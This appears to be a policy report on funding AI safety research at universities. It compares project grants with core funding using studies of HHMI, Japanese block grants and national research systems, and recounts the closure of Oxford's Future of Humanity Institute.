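Research engineers write and maintain the software that experiments run on. If one costs $150,000 a year in salary and benefits, three years would cost $450,000, nearly half of the largest grant in Schmidt Sciences' lower tier. AI companies hire from the same pool and can pay far more, so a university has to attract engineers with interesting work or job security, but a contract that ends with a grant offers no security.

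The work also outlasts the projects that pay for it. An engineer on a three-year contract could help with nine projects in a row of the median length that Hao and colleagues found, and the ninth might use code she wrote for the first. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) warns that academic software often stops working when its developers move on or the money for upkeep runs out. Building tools may do little for an academic career. Only 1.5 per cent of the papers in Hao and colleagues' data presented software tools, though this may be because conferences accept few such papers.

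Successive grants can in principle keep an engineer in post, but the odds are poor. NSF funded 19 per cent of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26 per cent, according to Allen and Taufer. If applications succeed independently of one another, the chance of at least one award from *n* applications is:

chance = 1 − (1 − success rate)ⁿ

At a 19 per cent success rate, a group needs to submit eight applications for a four-in-five chance of at least one award, and at 26 per cent it needs six. About 7.5 per cent of applications to the Alignment Project's first round succeeded, and at that rate a group would need 21. No grant pays for the time spent writing applications that fail.

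Sharing engineers reduces the risk. In the earlier example, five grants each paid a fifth of one engineer's salary. If each grant has an 80 per cent chance of being replaced when it ends, the chance that two or more lapse, leaving at least 40 per cent of the salary unfunded, is about one in four. If 50 such grants support a pool of ten engineers, the chance of losing funding for at least 40 per cent of the salaries is about one in 1,000. A university with such a pool can offer its engineers permanent jobs and charge each project for the hours it uses.

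The calculation assumes that grants end independently, which is doubtful in a field with so few funders. When a second Alignment Project round in 2026 became less likely, this affected every group that had counted on it at once. A pool of engineers is safer if it also serves biologists and economists, whose grants come from other funders, but the engineers may then know less about language models.

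Pools also favour large departments. Allen and Taufer report that in a group of 57 American computing departments, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, but hardly changed at the 25th percentile. A department near the top of that range can keep ten engineers busy, while a lecturer with one grant at a small university probably can't find anyone to share an engineer with.

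Groups of that size can sometimes borrow an engineer. Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees software engineering through its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, and Zachariadis and colleagues recommend national centres that would provide research software engineers alongside computing time. Borrowing suits a tool that only needs to be built once. It works less well for software that changes with every experiment, because by then the engineers who know the code have moved on to another group.

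For a small group, the need to keep engineers is the strongest argument for core funding. The sums need not be large. Keeping one engineer through a five-month gap between grants costs $62,500.

### Permanent posts

A permanent academic post can last 30 years, ten times as long as the longest awards in the field's open calls. If a professor costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, the post costs $7.5 million over 30 years, before inflation. A donor would have to give $6.25 million to endow the post if the university spent 4 per cent of the fund each year. A $5 million Schmidt Sciences award would not be enough for that, though it would pay the professor for 20 years if spent directly.

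Permanent staff matter to a young field partly because rules like the Alignment Project's often prevent researchers on short contracts from leading projects. Doctoral students also need supervisors who will still be there in four or five years. A university with no permanent academic in AI safety will find it hard to train anyone in the subject, even if many project grants are available.

The cheapest way for a donor to get professors working on AI safety is to recruit ones who already have permanent jobs. The university pays the professor's salary, and a project grant pays for the students, postdoctoral researchers and computing needed for the safety work. This is likely to work where established academics are interested, and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars instead of millions. But the professor can turn to another subject when the grant ends, and the department may fill its next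 vacancy with someone who has no interest in safety.

A donor can also pay for a new post's first few years if the university promises to continue it. Funding the same professor for five years would cost the donor $1.25 million and commit the university to paying $6.25 million over the next 25. Universities short of money are wary of making that promise. In the ARMA survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their institutions restricted fellowship applications, partly because of conditions like this one. Universities UK found in a survey of its members that 72 per cent were planning or considering cuts to funding for early-career researchers.

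Posts that depend on grants are not growing either. According to Universities UK's provisional analysis of staff records, the number of research-only academic staff has fallen by about 3 per cent since 2019–20, and by 4 per cent in engineering and technology. The figures do not separate out AI, which may well have grown while other subjects shrank.

Even an academic with an endowed salary may not be free to choose her own questions at first. Allen and Taufer point out that where promotion depends on winning grants, academics have good reason to study what funders will pay for, whether or not they think it is the most important work. A new professor whose salary is guaranteed for life if she is promoted may spend her first six years applying for the same grants as a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract.

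## What studies of other sciences show

Researchers have compared work funded by project grants with work funded more flexibly in American medicine, in Japanese universities and across whole countries. None of the main studies covers AI safety. Their conclusions differ, partly because the flexible funding they examined ranged from generous awards for elite scientists to small annual allowances.

### Long awards in American medical research

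The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private organisation that funds biomedical researchers at American universities. It chooses people instead of projects and lets them change direction. Most other academics in the field rely on the R01, the NIH's standard project grant, which pays for experiments planned in advance. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied whether the two kinds of funding lead to different research, following 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995.

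The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. The researchers gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. They dropped four HHMI scientists and 45 prizewinners who had no good match, which left 417 people.

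By one study's preferred estimate, an appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) raised a scientist's number of papers by 39 per cent, the number among the most-cited 5 per cent in the life sciences by 55 per cent, and the number among the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. HHMI scientists also published about 35 per cent more "flops", papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before. They moved to newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited them. The increase in both highly cited papers and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

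These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the top 1 per cent implies an increase of between about 23 and 215 per cent, and a simpler before-and-after comparison without the weighting gives 44 per cent. The two groups published at similar rates for the first three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

HHMI awards differ from NIH project grants in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters most.

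| | HHMI award | NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A person, whom the university nominates | A project |
| Length | Five years for most, three or seven for some | Three to five years |
| First renewal | Lenient | As strict as any other |
| If renewal fails | Two more years of funding to wind down | The money stops |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Limited |

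HHMI appoints people who are already doing exceptionally well. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 per cent, compared with 3.7 for the prizewinners. Weighting can correct for differences in publication records, but HHMI's jury also read each candidate's plans and may have recognised people who were about to try something new anyway. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule this out, but they argue that the results are not just due to HHMI picking rising stars, because talent alone would not explain the extra flops.

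HHMI also gives large awards, and its scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers did. A funder that replaced its project grants with HHMI-style awards of the same total value might therefore support fewer people and get no more papers, although some of them might matter more.

The benefit of a longer award depends on how strict its early reviews are. In Gustavo Manso's mathematical model of how to reward people for exploring, the best contract tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives people feedback along the way. Suppose a new line of research has a 30 per cent chance of producing results within three years and a 60 per cent chance within seven, while a safe line has a 90 per cent chance within three. If a researcher needs results to renew her grant after three years, choosing the new line gives her a 70 per cent chance of losing it. If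 she doesn't need results until year seven, the chance falls to 40 per cent. But a seven-year award with a strict review in year three would be no safer than a three-year grant.

HHMI's reviews roughly followed the model. About 15 per cent of appointments ended at the first review, where recent publications made no detectable difference to the decision. At the second review, 28 per cent of the remaining appointments ended, and scientists with more papers were more likely to stay. By then about four in ten of the group had left. Because HHMI's funding depended on these reviews, the study cannot show what happens when a group gets flexible funding without a serious review.

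Project grants can also give researchers more freedom in practice than their terms suggest. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH funded the application anyway, and he put most of his effort into the third project, which later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if it had failed.

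### Small block grants in Japan

Project grants and core funding are easier to compare in Japan, where professors have long had access to both. When Wang, Lee and Walsh compared them in *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), a professor's unit typically received about $25,000 a year for research without competing for it, and could also apply for project grants. They surveyed researchers about the funding behind one published paper each. About 27 per cent replied, and the main analysis covers 1,334 papers from 2001 to 2006.

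They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. A paper that cited a robotics journal and a child psychology journal would probably score higher than one that cited two robotics journals. On average, papers from competitively funded projects scored 0.35 points higher than papers from block-funded ones, a modest difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. But when they estimated the effect for separate groups, competition did not favour all of them.

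| Lead researcher | Novelty of competitively funded papers, compared with block-funded ones |
|---|---|
| Associate or full professor | +0.60 |
| Assistant professor | −0.34 |
| Man | +0.40 |
| Woman | −0.55 |
| At one of the top seven universities | +0.89 |
| At another university | +0.25 |

The difference by rank is more reliable than the other two. The difference between universities could be due to chance. The difference between men and women is also uncertain, because women led only 5 per cent of the papers and the result lost statistical significance when Wang and colleagues defined competitive funding in other ways.

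Competitions might pick more novel projects, or the grants might change what researchers do. To separate these explanations, the authors split the papers according to whether the project had gone as planned. The overall advantage of competitive funding was similar in both groups (0.37 and 0.41 points), which suggests that competitions chose more novel ideas but did not make the winners more inventive. Among assistant professors, however, competitive funding did much worse in projects that had changed course. Junior researchers may have felt bound to deliver what they had promised, or lacked the experience to bend the rules of a grant. The authors acknowledge that the test relies on "perhaps heroic assumptions".

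The survey covered only projects that led to a paper. If ambitious block-funded projects failed more often and left nothing to publish, block funding would look more cautious than it was. A project counted as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the university, even if that money was a company donation.

### Comparing whole countries

Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*, came to a conclusion more favourable to core funding. Governments count research spending in different ways, so they compared changes in spending and output instead of levels:

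efficiency = percentage rise in highly cited papers ÷ percentage rise in funding

ScienceNordic's *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science* compares 17 countries by dividing the percentage increase in their highly cited papers by the percentage increase in their funding. A country that increased its funding by 50 per cent and its highly cited papers by 60 per cent would score 1.2. Funding accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the variation in highly cited output. Countries that relied more on competitive project grants, such as the UK and Finland, got less from each increase in spending than countries with more core funding, such as the Netherlands and Spain. The most efficient systems combined generous core funding with regular evaluation of past research.

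Efficiency tended to be lower in countries where university managers had more autonomy, with a correlation of −0.58. Because the sample had only 17 countries, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to −0.83. If the relationship is real, core funding may work best when researchers control it, and a block grant absorbed into a university's common account may do much less good.

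The seventeen countries also differ in their languages, wages and mix of subjects, so the form of funding may not explain the pattern. Sandström and Van den Besselaar call for more and better data. The journal published a correction to the paper in 2024, and anyone using the paper's figures should check them against the correction.

Project grants and core funding also overlap. OECD (2018) points out that governments now hold competitions in which research centres win several years of funding, and increasingly tie core funding to performance. England's QR grant is core funding of this kind, which universities compete for through the national research assessment.

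The Japanese and international results can both be right, because a paper may be novel without attracting many citations. Wang and colleagues also compared projects that had already received money, so their results leave out the time researchers spent on failed applications. That time does affect a comparison of whole countries, because it leaves researchers less time to write papers.

### What competitions cost and how well they choose

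The HHMI data suggest that researchers with secure funding can spend less effort applying for grants. Among scientists who applied for R01 grants between 2003 and 2008, those with HHMI funding submitted 3.2 applications on average and the prizewinners submitted 5.1. HHMI's own review took six weeks and required five papers and a short plan, whereas an NIH review took at least three months and usually required extensive evidence of earlier results.

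In AI safety, competition for the Alignment Project's first round might have cost applicants £3.6 million by a rough calculation, or 13 per cent of the £27 million available. This assumes that each of the 800 applications took three weeks to write, which is only a guess, and that each of the resulting 2,400 weeks cost £1,500. Teams that won nothing would have borne more than nine-tenths of the cost. Some of the work was still useful, since a team can reuse a good plan elsewhere.

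Grant competitions might still be worthwhile if reviewers chose well. Wang and colleagues describe a study of the NIH in which Li and Agha found that applications with better review scores produced more highly cited papers and more patents. Reviewers are much less reliable in close cases. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the gap between winning and losing NIH scores is too small for reviewers to detect reliably. Bornmann and colleagues found that, in four European programmes, productive applicants who narrowly missed out tended to have stronger publication records than the winners, both before and after the decision.

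UK AISI's staff could probably tell the best proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist from the worst, but the research on other funders gives little reason to think that the 60th, which won an award, was better than the 61st, which did not.

Applicants just above and just below a grant's cut-off are much alike except that one group gets the money, so economists can compare the two groups to estimate what the grant achieves. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study of this kind by Jacob and Lefgren, who found that NIH funding had a small effect on citations, often too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps many of the people who narrowly lost found money elsewhere. Safety researchers have fewer other places to look for funding, so a narrow loss may do them more harm.

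Grant competitions may also penalise unusual ideas. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes evidence that the European Research Council's selection works against high-risk research, and that a Swiss funder's reviewers gave lower ratings to scientists with novel records. Winning a European grant made early-career researchers more likely to take risks than unsuccessful applicants, but had no such effect on senior researchers. The Japanese results suggest the opposite for junior staff. The difference may be due to the terms of the grants or to how each study measured risk.

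*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examines education researchers with grants from the US National Science Foundation. The novelty of a proposal made no consistent difference to how much the money increased their output or the standing of the journals they published in. This gives little support to funders who prefer cautious proposals because they expect more papers from them. Projects that covered a wider range of topics did slightly better for publications. The study covered only researchers who had won grants, so it cannot show what became of the unusual proposals that reviewers rejected.

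### The evidence against core funding

The Japanese averages are the clearest evidence in this section against core funding. Scientists receive block grants whether or not they have a new idea, and Wang and colleagues accept that some of the money may go to less novel or less productive scientists. Even when reviewers make mistakes, a competition can do better than no selection.

Linking core funding to past performance reduces that problem but tends to favour established groups. *Research Performance Based Funding Systems*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that such systems concentrate money in organisations that already perform well. A new safety group at a minor university would have no record to reward. HHMI has a similar bias because its jury looks for people who have already published important work independently of their mentors.

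Critics also worry that groups with secure money will keep working on old topics. None of these studies tests that directly. HHMI's scientists changed topics more than the prizewinners did, but they knew they would eventually face a demanding review. Their experience supports long, flexible awards that a funder can stop, but it is weak evidence for permanently funding a centre.

### What carries over to AI safety

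There is probably no comparable study of AI safety. The HHMI study needed more than a decade of publications from dozens of scientists with long awards and hundreds of similar scientists without them, and AI safety has had few such awards. Individual histories, such as that of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cannot show how the same people would have fared with different funding. The Japanese survey included computer science, but its sample came from a database of mainly journal articles, and AI researchers publish mostly at conferences.

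In Japan, junior researchers did their more novel work with money they did not have to compete for. This may be the most useful finding for AI safety, because a young field depends heavily on people without established reputations. But until recently junior academics in Japan did not face the insecurity of an American-style tenure track, and a postdoctoral researcher whose contract is about to end needs a salary before she can benefit from a small flexible allowance.

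The size of the Japanese allowance also limits the comparison. Ignoring inflation, $25,000 would pay for the computing in one typical AI project, by the estimate in the previous section, but for only two months of a research engineer's time. HHMI's awards, which support laboratories of 10 to 25 people, are closer to what a computing-heavy safety group would need, but nobody can separate the effect of the freedom they give from the effect of the money.

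HHMI's gains took four or five years to appear, which may be too slow for donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. The delay could be shorter in AI safety, where a typical experiment takes months and doesn't require breeding mice. But recruiting and training people for a new group takes about as long in any field. Fast-moving research also strengthens the case for letting a group change direction without asking permission, whatever the length of its grant.

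A scientist who lost an HHMI award had two years to find other money and could apply to the NIH, which had a budget of $28.4 billion in 2007. AI safety has few funders, so a group that loses its main donor may have to close. The threat of losing an award could therefore push safety researchers towards cautious work more strongly than it pushed HHMI's scientists, unless the donor promised a similar winding-down period.

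Citations are also an awkward measure of success in AI safety research. If a group carefully tests a proposed safety method and finds that it fails, the paper could be very useful to a company about to rely on that method. But other researchers may have little reason to cite it, so it would probably count as a flop by the HHMI study's measure.

Funders could get better evidence by running an experiment. They could take applicants whom reviewers rated about equally and randomly give half of them project grants and the other half flexible money of the same value and length. This would separate the effect of the type of funding from the effects of who was selected and how generous the funding was. Even if flexible money had a large effect, such as raising the share of groups that produced something important from 30 to 50 per cent, funders would need about 93 groups in each half to have an 80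 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards. That is about 186 groups, while the Alignment Project's first round made 60 awards in total.

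## What happened at university centres that relied on outside money

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, relied on outside money for 19 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and it became one of the first academic groups to work on AI safety. It had little money for a decade. In 2018 it received a single grant about three times as large as the total its main funders had given in its first 11 years, and it could not spend it all. Its history therefore offers a rough test of whether a lack of money or the host university holds back a research group.

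The fullest account is Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed, and he warns readers that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

### Small grants and scattered work

FHI began with a gift from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. He gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Martin's gift also created what is now the Oxford Martin School, which kept supporting the institute after those three years. The table lists the main awards that Sandberg records.

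| Years | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–12 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–14 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| 2013–16 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | About £1 million | Donations, including £225,000 to supplement the second Martin School award |
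| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | $1.8 million | Grants to FHI researchers |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | General support |

Sandberg puts the Martin School's share of funding from 2005 to 2016 at 60 per cent, with 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Those three sources gave about £4.4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. His percentages seem to leave out the competitive research grants, so the Martin School's true share was probably lower.

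In its early years the institute employed only three researchers besides its director. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. The staff did the work the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. They published 40 journal papers in under two years, but Sandberg concedes that they may have written a fair number of them to satisfy funders. The institute also had to hire people whose work would make sense to the faculty on the appointment panels.

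Sandberg quotes a member of the institute who blamed its scattered research on a lack of unrestricted money. The member worried that private donors would see the less relevant work and decide not to give. A group that needs restricted grants to survive can't easily stop taking them, because the work they fund makes it look less deserving of unrestricted money.

One example is the Amlin project, which brought in a fifth of the income in Sandberg's breakdown. The company wanted to know whether insurers that relied on the same few models of natural disasters might all fail together, and FHI's researchers developed a way to score that risk. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute later took it over.

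The broader money let the institute change direction. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, before most academics took the subject seriously. The Martin School's second award was for research on long-range technological change, which was broad enough to include AI. With a narrower grant, Bostrom might have had to keep to his original outline, although the geneticist Mario Capecchi departed from his NIH proposal. People remember this change because it succeeded, and there is no comparable record of changes that led nowhere.

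### A grant that went partly unspent

Donors became much more interested after *Superintelligence* was published. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg describes this money as unrestricted. Researchers used it to set up their own teams, and the institute started a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship for doctoral students. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, with desks in every available corner.

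Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 grant "would remain unspent" because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring. He does not say how much was left. Former staff and others discussed the closure in the comments on *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Sandberg's report. One anonymous commenter thought FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, but seems to have inferred this from the size of the grants, so the figure is little better than a guess.

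Even without a freeze, the £13.3 million grant would have lasted just over four years with 40 staff costing £80,000 each, or £3.2 million a year in total. Another forum commenter had assumed that FHI had an endowment it could live on indefinitely. If the university had invested the whole grant and spent 4 per cent of it a year, the income would have been £532,000, enough for six or seven people. Lack of money therefore did not stop the institute from growing in 2020, but the institute would have needed another large grant within a few years.

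Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2020, according to the institute's closing statement. Ough reports that the faculty occasionally agreed to exceptions, but by June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

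### What limited administrative capacity meant

One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with them, confirmed the number on the forum. At five minutes per email, that is about 26 hours of work. Much of this work would be the same for a larger grant, so a group whose university processes grants slowly has good reason to prefer one big award to ten small ones.

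A big award creates different work, however, because the group uses it to hire people, and each appointment needs a panel, a contract and a place on the university's pay scale. Ough notes that FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

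Some opportunities disappeared while staff waited. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a former member of Bostrom's team says that the institute lost a new hire because the faculty was slow. Jan Kulveit, who led an FHI project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world before the second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

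For several years FHI's ability to spend its money depended on a few of its own administrators, who worked extremely long hours to make up for the delays. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's operations, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Flynn wrote that this overwork had terrible consequences for his colleagues' health and families, and that he did not want others to copy it. When Singh left in 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

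Low overhead may have contributed to the problem. If Open Philanthropy had applied its present limit of 10 per cent, the 2018 grant would have included at most £1.2 million for overhead, or about £300,000 a year over four years. The faculty might have received only part of that, depending on how Oxford divided it. Neither Sandberg nor Ough blames the overhead rate, and Oxford had other reasons to be unhappy with the institute. Still, three extra administrators at £50,000 each would have cost £150,000 a year, under 5 per cent of the estimated cost of FHI's staff. A grant that paid for them directly would have shown whether the faculty could not process more appointments or did not want to.

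### The dispute with the faculty

Oxford has explained very little in public. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it closed FHI because it did not have the operational bandwidth to manage it, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Officially, the university told Ough that it had considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close the institute. A spokesperson called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. None of this explains the freeze of 2020. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough.

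The best evidence for the faculty's side comes from people who worked at FHI. Sandberg admits that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship with its hosts. He says staff misjudged how other parts of the university would receive their messages and kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager who dealt with the faculty for four years, was blunter in the discussion under Pablo's post. He thought Bostrom's incompetence in managing that relationship was probably the largest single cause of the closure. He also objected to FHI praising its administrators for overworking when it could have fixed the cause of the overwork. His account deserves weight because he had some success repairing relations himself, though he left before the freeze. Flynn disagreed with him about the closure and wrote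 that Oxford had killed FHI.

The faculty's recorded complaints about the institute were mostly small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They also forgot to cancel a phone card they had bought for a visitor, and the faculty had to pay the bills. The faculty may have been less willing to trust the institute with rapid hiring because it already regarded the institute as careless.

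FHI also asked its main donor, Open Philanthropy, to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. Open Philanthropy had given the largest donation in the faculty's history, but it evidently could not change how the faculty treated the people it was funding. It might have had more influence before it made the grant, when it could still have asked for a written agreement on hiring.

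Unrestricted money may even have worsened FHI's relationship with the faculty. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. When FHI had less money, it had to produce conventional academic work to win grants and get its appointments approved. Once it had money with fewer obligations, it could stop doing some of the work that the faculty respected. Supporters of core funding want researchers to have this freedom, but FHI still needed the faculty's consent to employ anyone.

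Two events that complicate this account came after the freeze began, so they cannot have caused it. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. Someone passed it to the faculty, and Bostrom believes it set the institute back by about a year. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. It told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

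### Short contracts

FHI hired most people for two or three years, and Sandberg defends the practice. He writes that dismissing someone from the university is basically impossible, so a short contract was the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate. He estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30 per cent of the people it hired. He also thinks the insecurity discouraged applicants who mainly wanted a career, leaving those who loved the work.

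The philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out on the forum that such contracts also exclude many mid-career academics. Someone with a permanent post and a family is unlikely to give it up for a job that may end in two years, even if she cares about the subject. FHI lacked experience of how universities work, and these contracts may have left it with fewer senior people who had that experience.

Short contracts also made FHI very vulnerable to a hiring freeze. If it had 40 people on three-year contracts and extended 30 per cent of them as usual, a freeze would leave it with 12 after three years, even if the faculty dismissed nobody. An institute with permanent staff could have waited out a freeze of that length, though its donors would have had to pay for people who turned out to be unsuitable.

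Senior staff considered four solutions: joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university, or appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom led its research. Ough reports that they were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. The talks with the physicists failed. Some staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the move, but Ough gives no evidence that they did.

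### The team that left

Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on the governance of AI, meaning the rules and institutions that should control how people build and use it. The programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape what Sandberg calls "bureaucratic restrictions" and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg considers it a great success.

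The closest thing to a controlled comparison in this history involves two parts of an Oxford institute that worked under the same faculty until 2021, when the governance researchers left. Their group continued after the rest of the institute closed, which suggests that they did not need Oxford to carry on.

The comparison is not a fair test, however, because the governance team had its own leader and a subject that governments were starting to care about. Its research mostly needed people and computers, so it could leave without losing a laboratory. The senior researchers who stayed had more varied interests and might have found it harder to raise money as an independent group. Some of FHI's fall in numbers by 2022 was also due to the departure of its largest team rather than the freeze.

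Leaving a university has disadvantages, even though the governance centre survived it. An independent organisation has to run its own payroll and find its own offices, and it cannot award doctorates. At Oxford, FHI could draw doctoral students from law, engineering, medicine and zoology. An independent group may still work with such students, but a university has to admit and examine them.

### Centres that stayed in universities

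The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, stayed in its university but relied on BERI to hire machine-learning engineers. The engineers did work similar to what Kulveit wanted for his forecasts, but Berkeley did not have to employ them or contract with them. The arrangement suits a specific task better than a permanent team, because an engineer on another organisation's payroll has no claim to a university post when the money ends.

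Two centres with close links to FHI began at Cambridge, an old university not known for moving quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls it a sibling institute with the same central concern. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, with a £10 million grant.

The Cambridge centres' histories differed from FHI's, so FHI's collapse does not show that old universities cannot host research on these subjects. The Cambridge centres had different leaders, funders and departments, any of which could explain the difference. Ó hÉigeartaigh's move also gave at least one of them a first manager who had seen what happened when an institute neglected its faculty.

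Cambridge also shows how much a group can depend on one academic. David Krueger's safety group was there when it received its computing grant in 2021, but he has since moved to Montreal. Funding for a single professor's group is more likely to lose its purpose when the professor leaves than funding for a centre where other permanent staff can take over from the founder.

The Global Priorities Institute was a closer comparison for FHI because it was also at Oxford. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good, and some of its research was on AI risk. Writing about FHI in November 2024, Ough noted that the institute had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy and described it as more academically legible. Its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals and held 20 academic workshops. People from its programme for economics graduates went on to universities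 such as MIT and Stanford.

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its history of its seven years gives no reason. If its money ran out, the case would support the view that centres need longer funding. If the faculty lost interest, the case would show that conventional academic success does not protect a centre from losing its host's support. Without knowing the reason, a donor can conclude only that doing the academic work the Future of Humanity Institute neglected did not guarantee survival.

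The Global Priorities Institute recruited a senior academic without creating a permanent post. Vivalt explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute. The institute gained an established economist, and she kept her permanent post in Toronto, though she had to return there to teach in the autumn. Such an arrangement can help a new centre to start, but the centre has to find another leader when the leave ends.

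These centres are not a representative sample. FHI's history is unusually well documented because it closed after a quarrel and its former staff write a lot. A centre that quietly ran out of money, or whose department processed its appointments without trouble, would leave much less evidence. Readers can infer from these cases that a large unrestricted grant is sometimes not enough, but not how often a host university is the main obstacle.

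Work on AI safety continued elsewhere at Oxford. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Other scientists at the university won funding from ARIA to develop safer AI systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor’s Oration 2025* (2025). FHI's £13.3 million grant was a record for its faculty, whereas science departments are used to large grants and teams of people on fixed-term contracts. A donor considering a grant of that size could ask the host department how many research staff it appointed last year and how long each appointment took.

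## Ways to combine core and project funding

No published proposal appears to set out a full dual-support system for AI safety, in which groups would receive a standing budget alongside their project grants, but people in and around the field have suggested parts of one. *How can we secure more research positions*, a post from the effective altruism community, proposes that a non-profit choose a researcher and fund their position at a university. The department could veto the choice but would otherwise treat the researcher as its own, without the usual non-research duties. This would protect one person's time, but it would not pay for an engineer or a computing cluster. The post is about safeguarding future lives in general, not only about AI.

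Two other suggestions concern the size and length of awards. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asks funders to allow for the higher cost of research with human participants, and cites the Alignment Project as a programme aimed mainly at technical work. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, argues that some neglected areas, such as supply chain security, may need the "large, long-term investments" that governments usually provide. A government could provide these through core funding or a long series of projects.

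The approaches below come from science policy or from AI research as a whole, so a safety funder would have to adapt them.

### A public top-up for charity grants

England adds public money to the grants that universities win from charities. The money comes from the charity element of QR, which will be £223 million in 2026–27 out of a QR total of £2,024 million, according to Research England (2026). UKRI's *QR charity support fund technical guide* describes how Research England divides it:

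1. It adds together each university's eligible research grants from charities and its income from charities for general research studentships.
2. It multiplies the total by 1.12 for universities in inner London and 1.08 for those in outer London, to allow for higher costs.
3. It averages the result over four years.
4. It shares out the fund in proportion to these averages, with no minimum or maximum.

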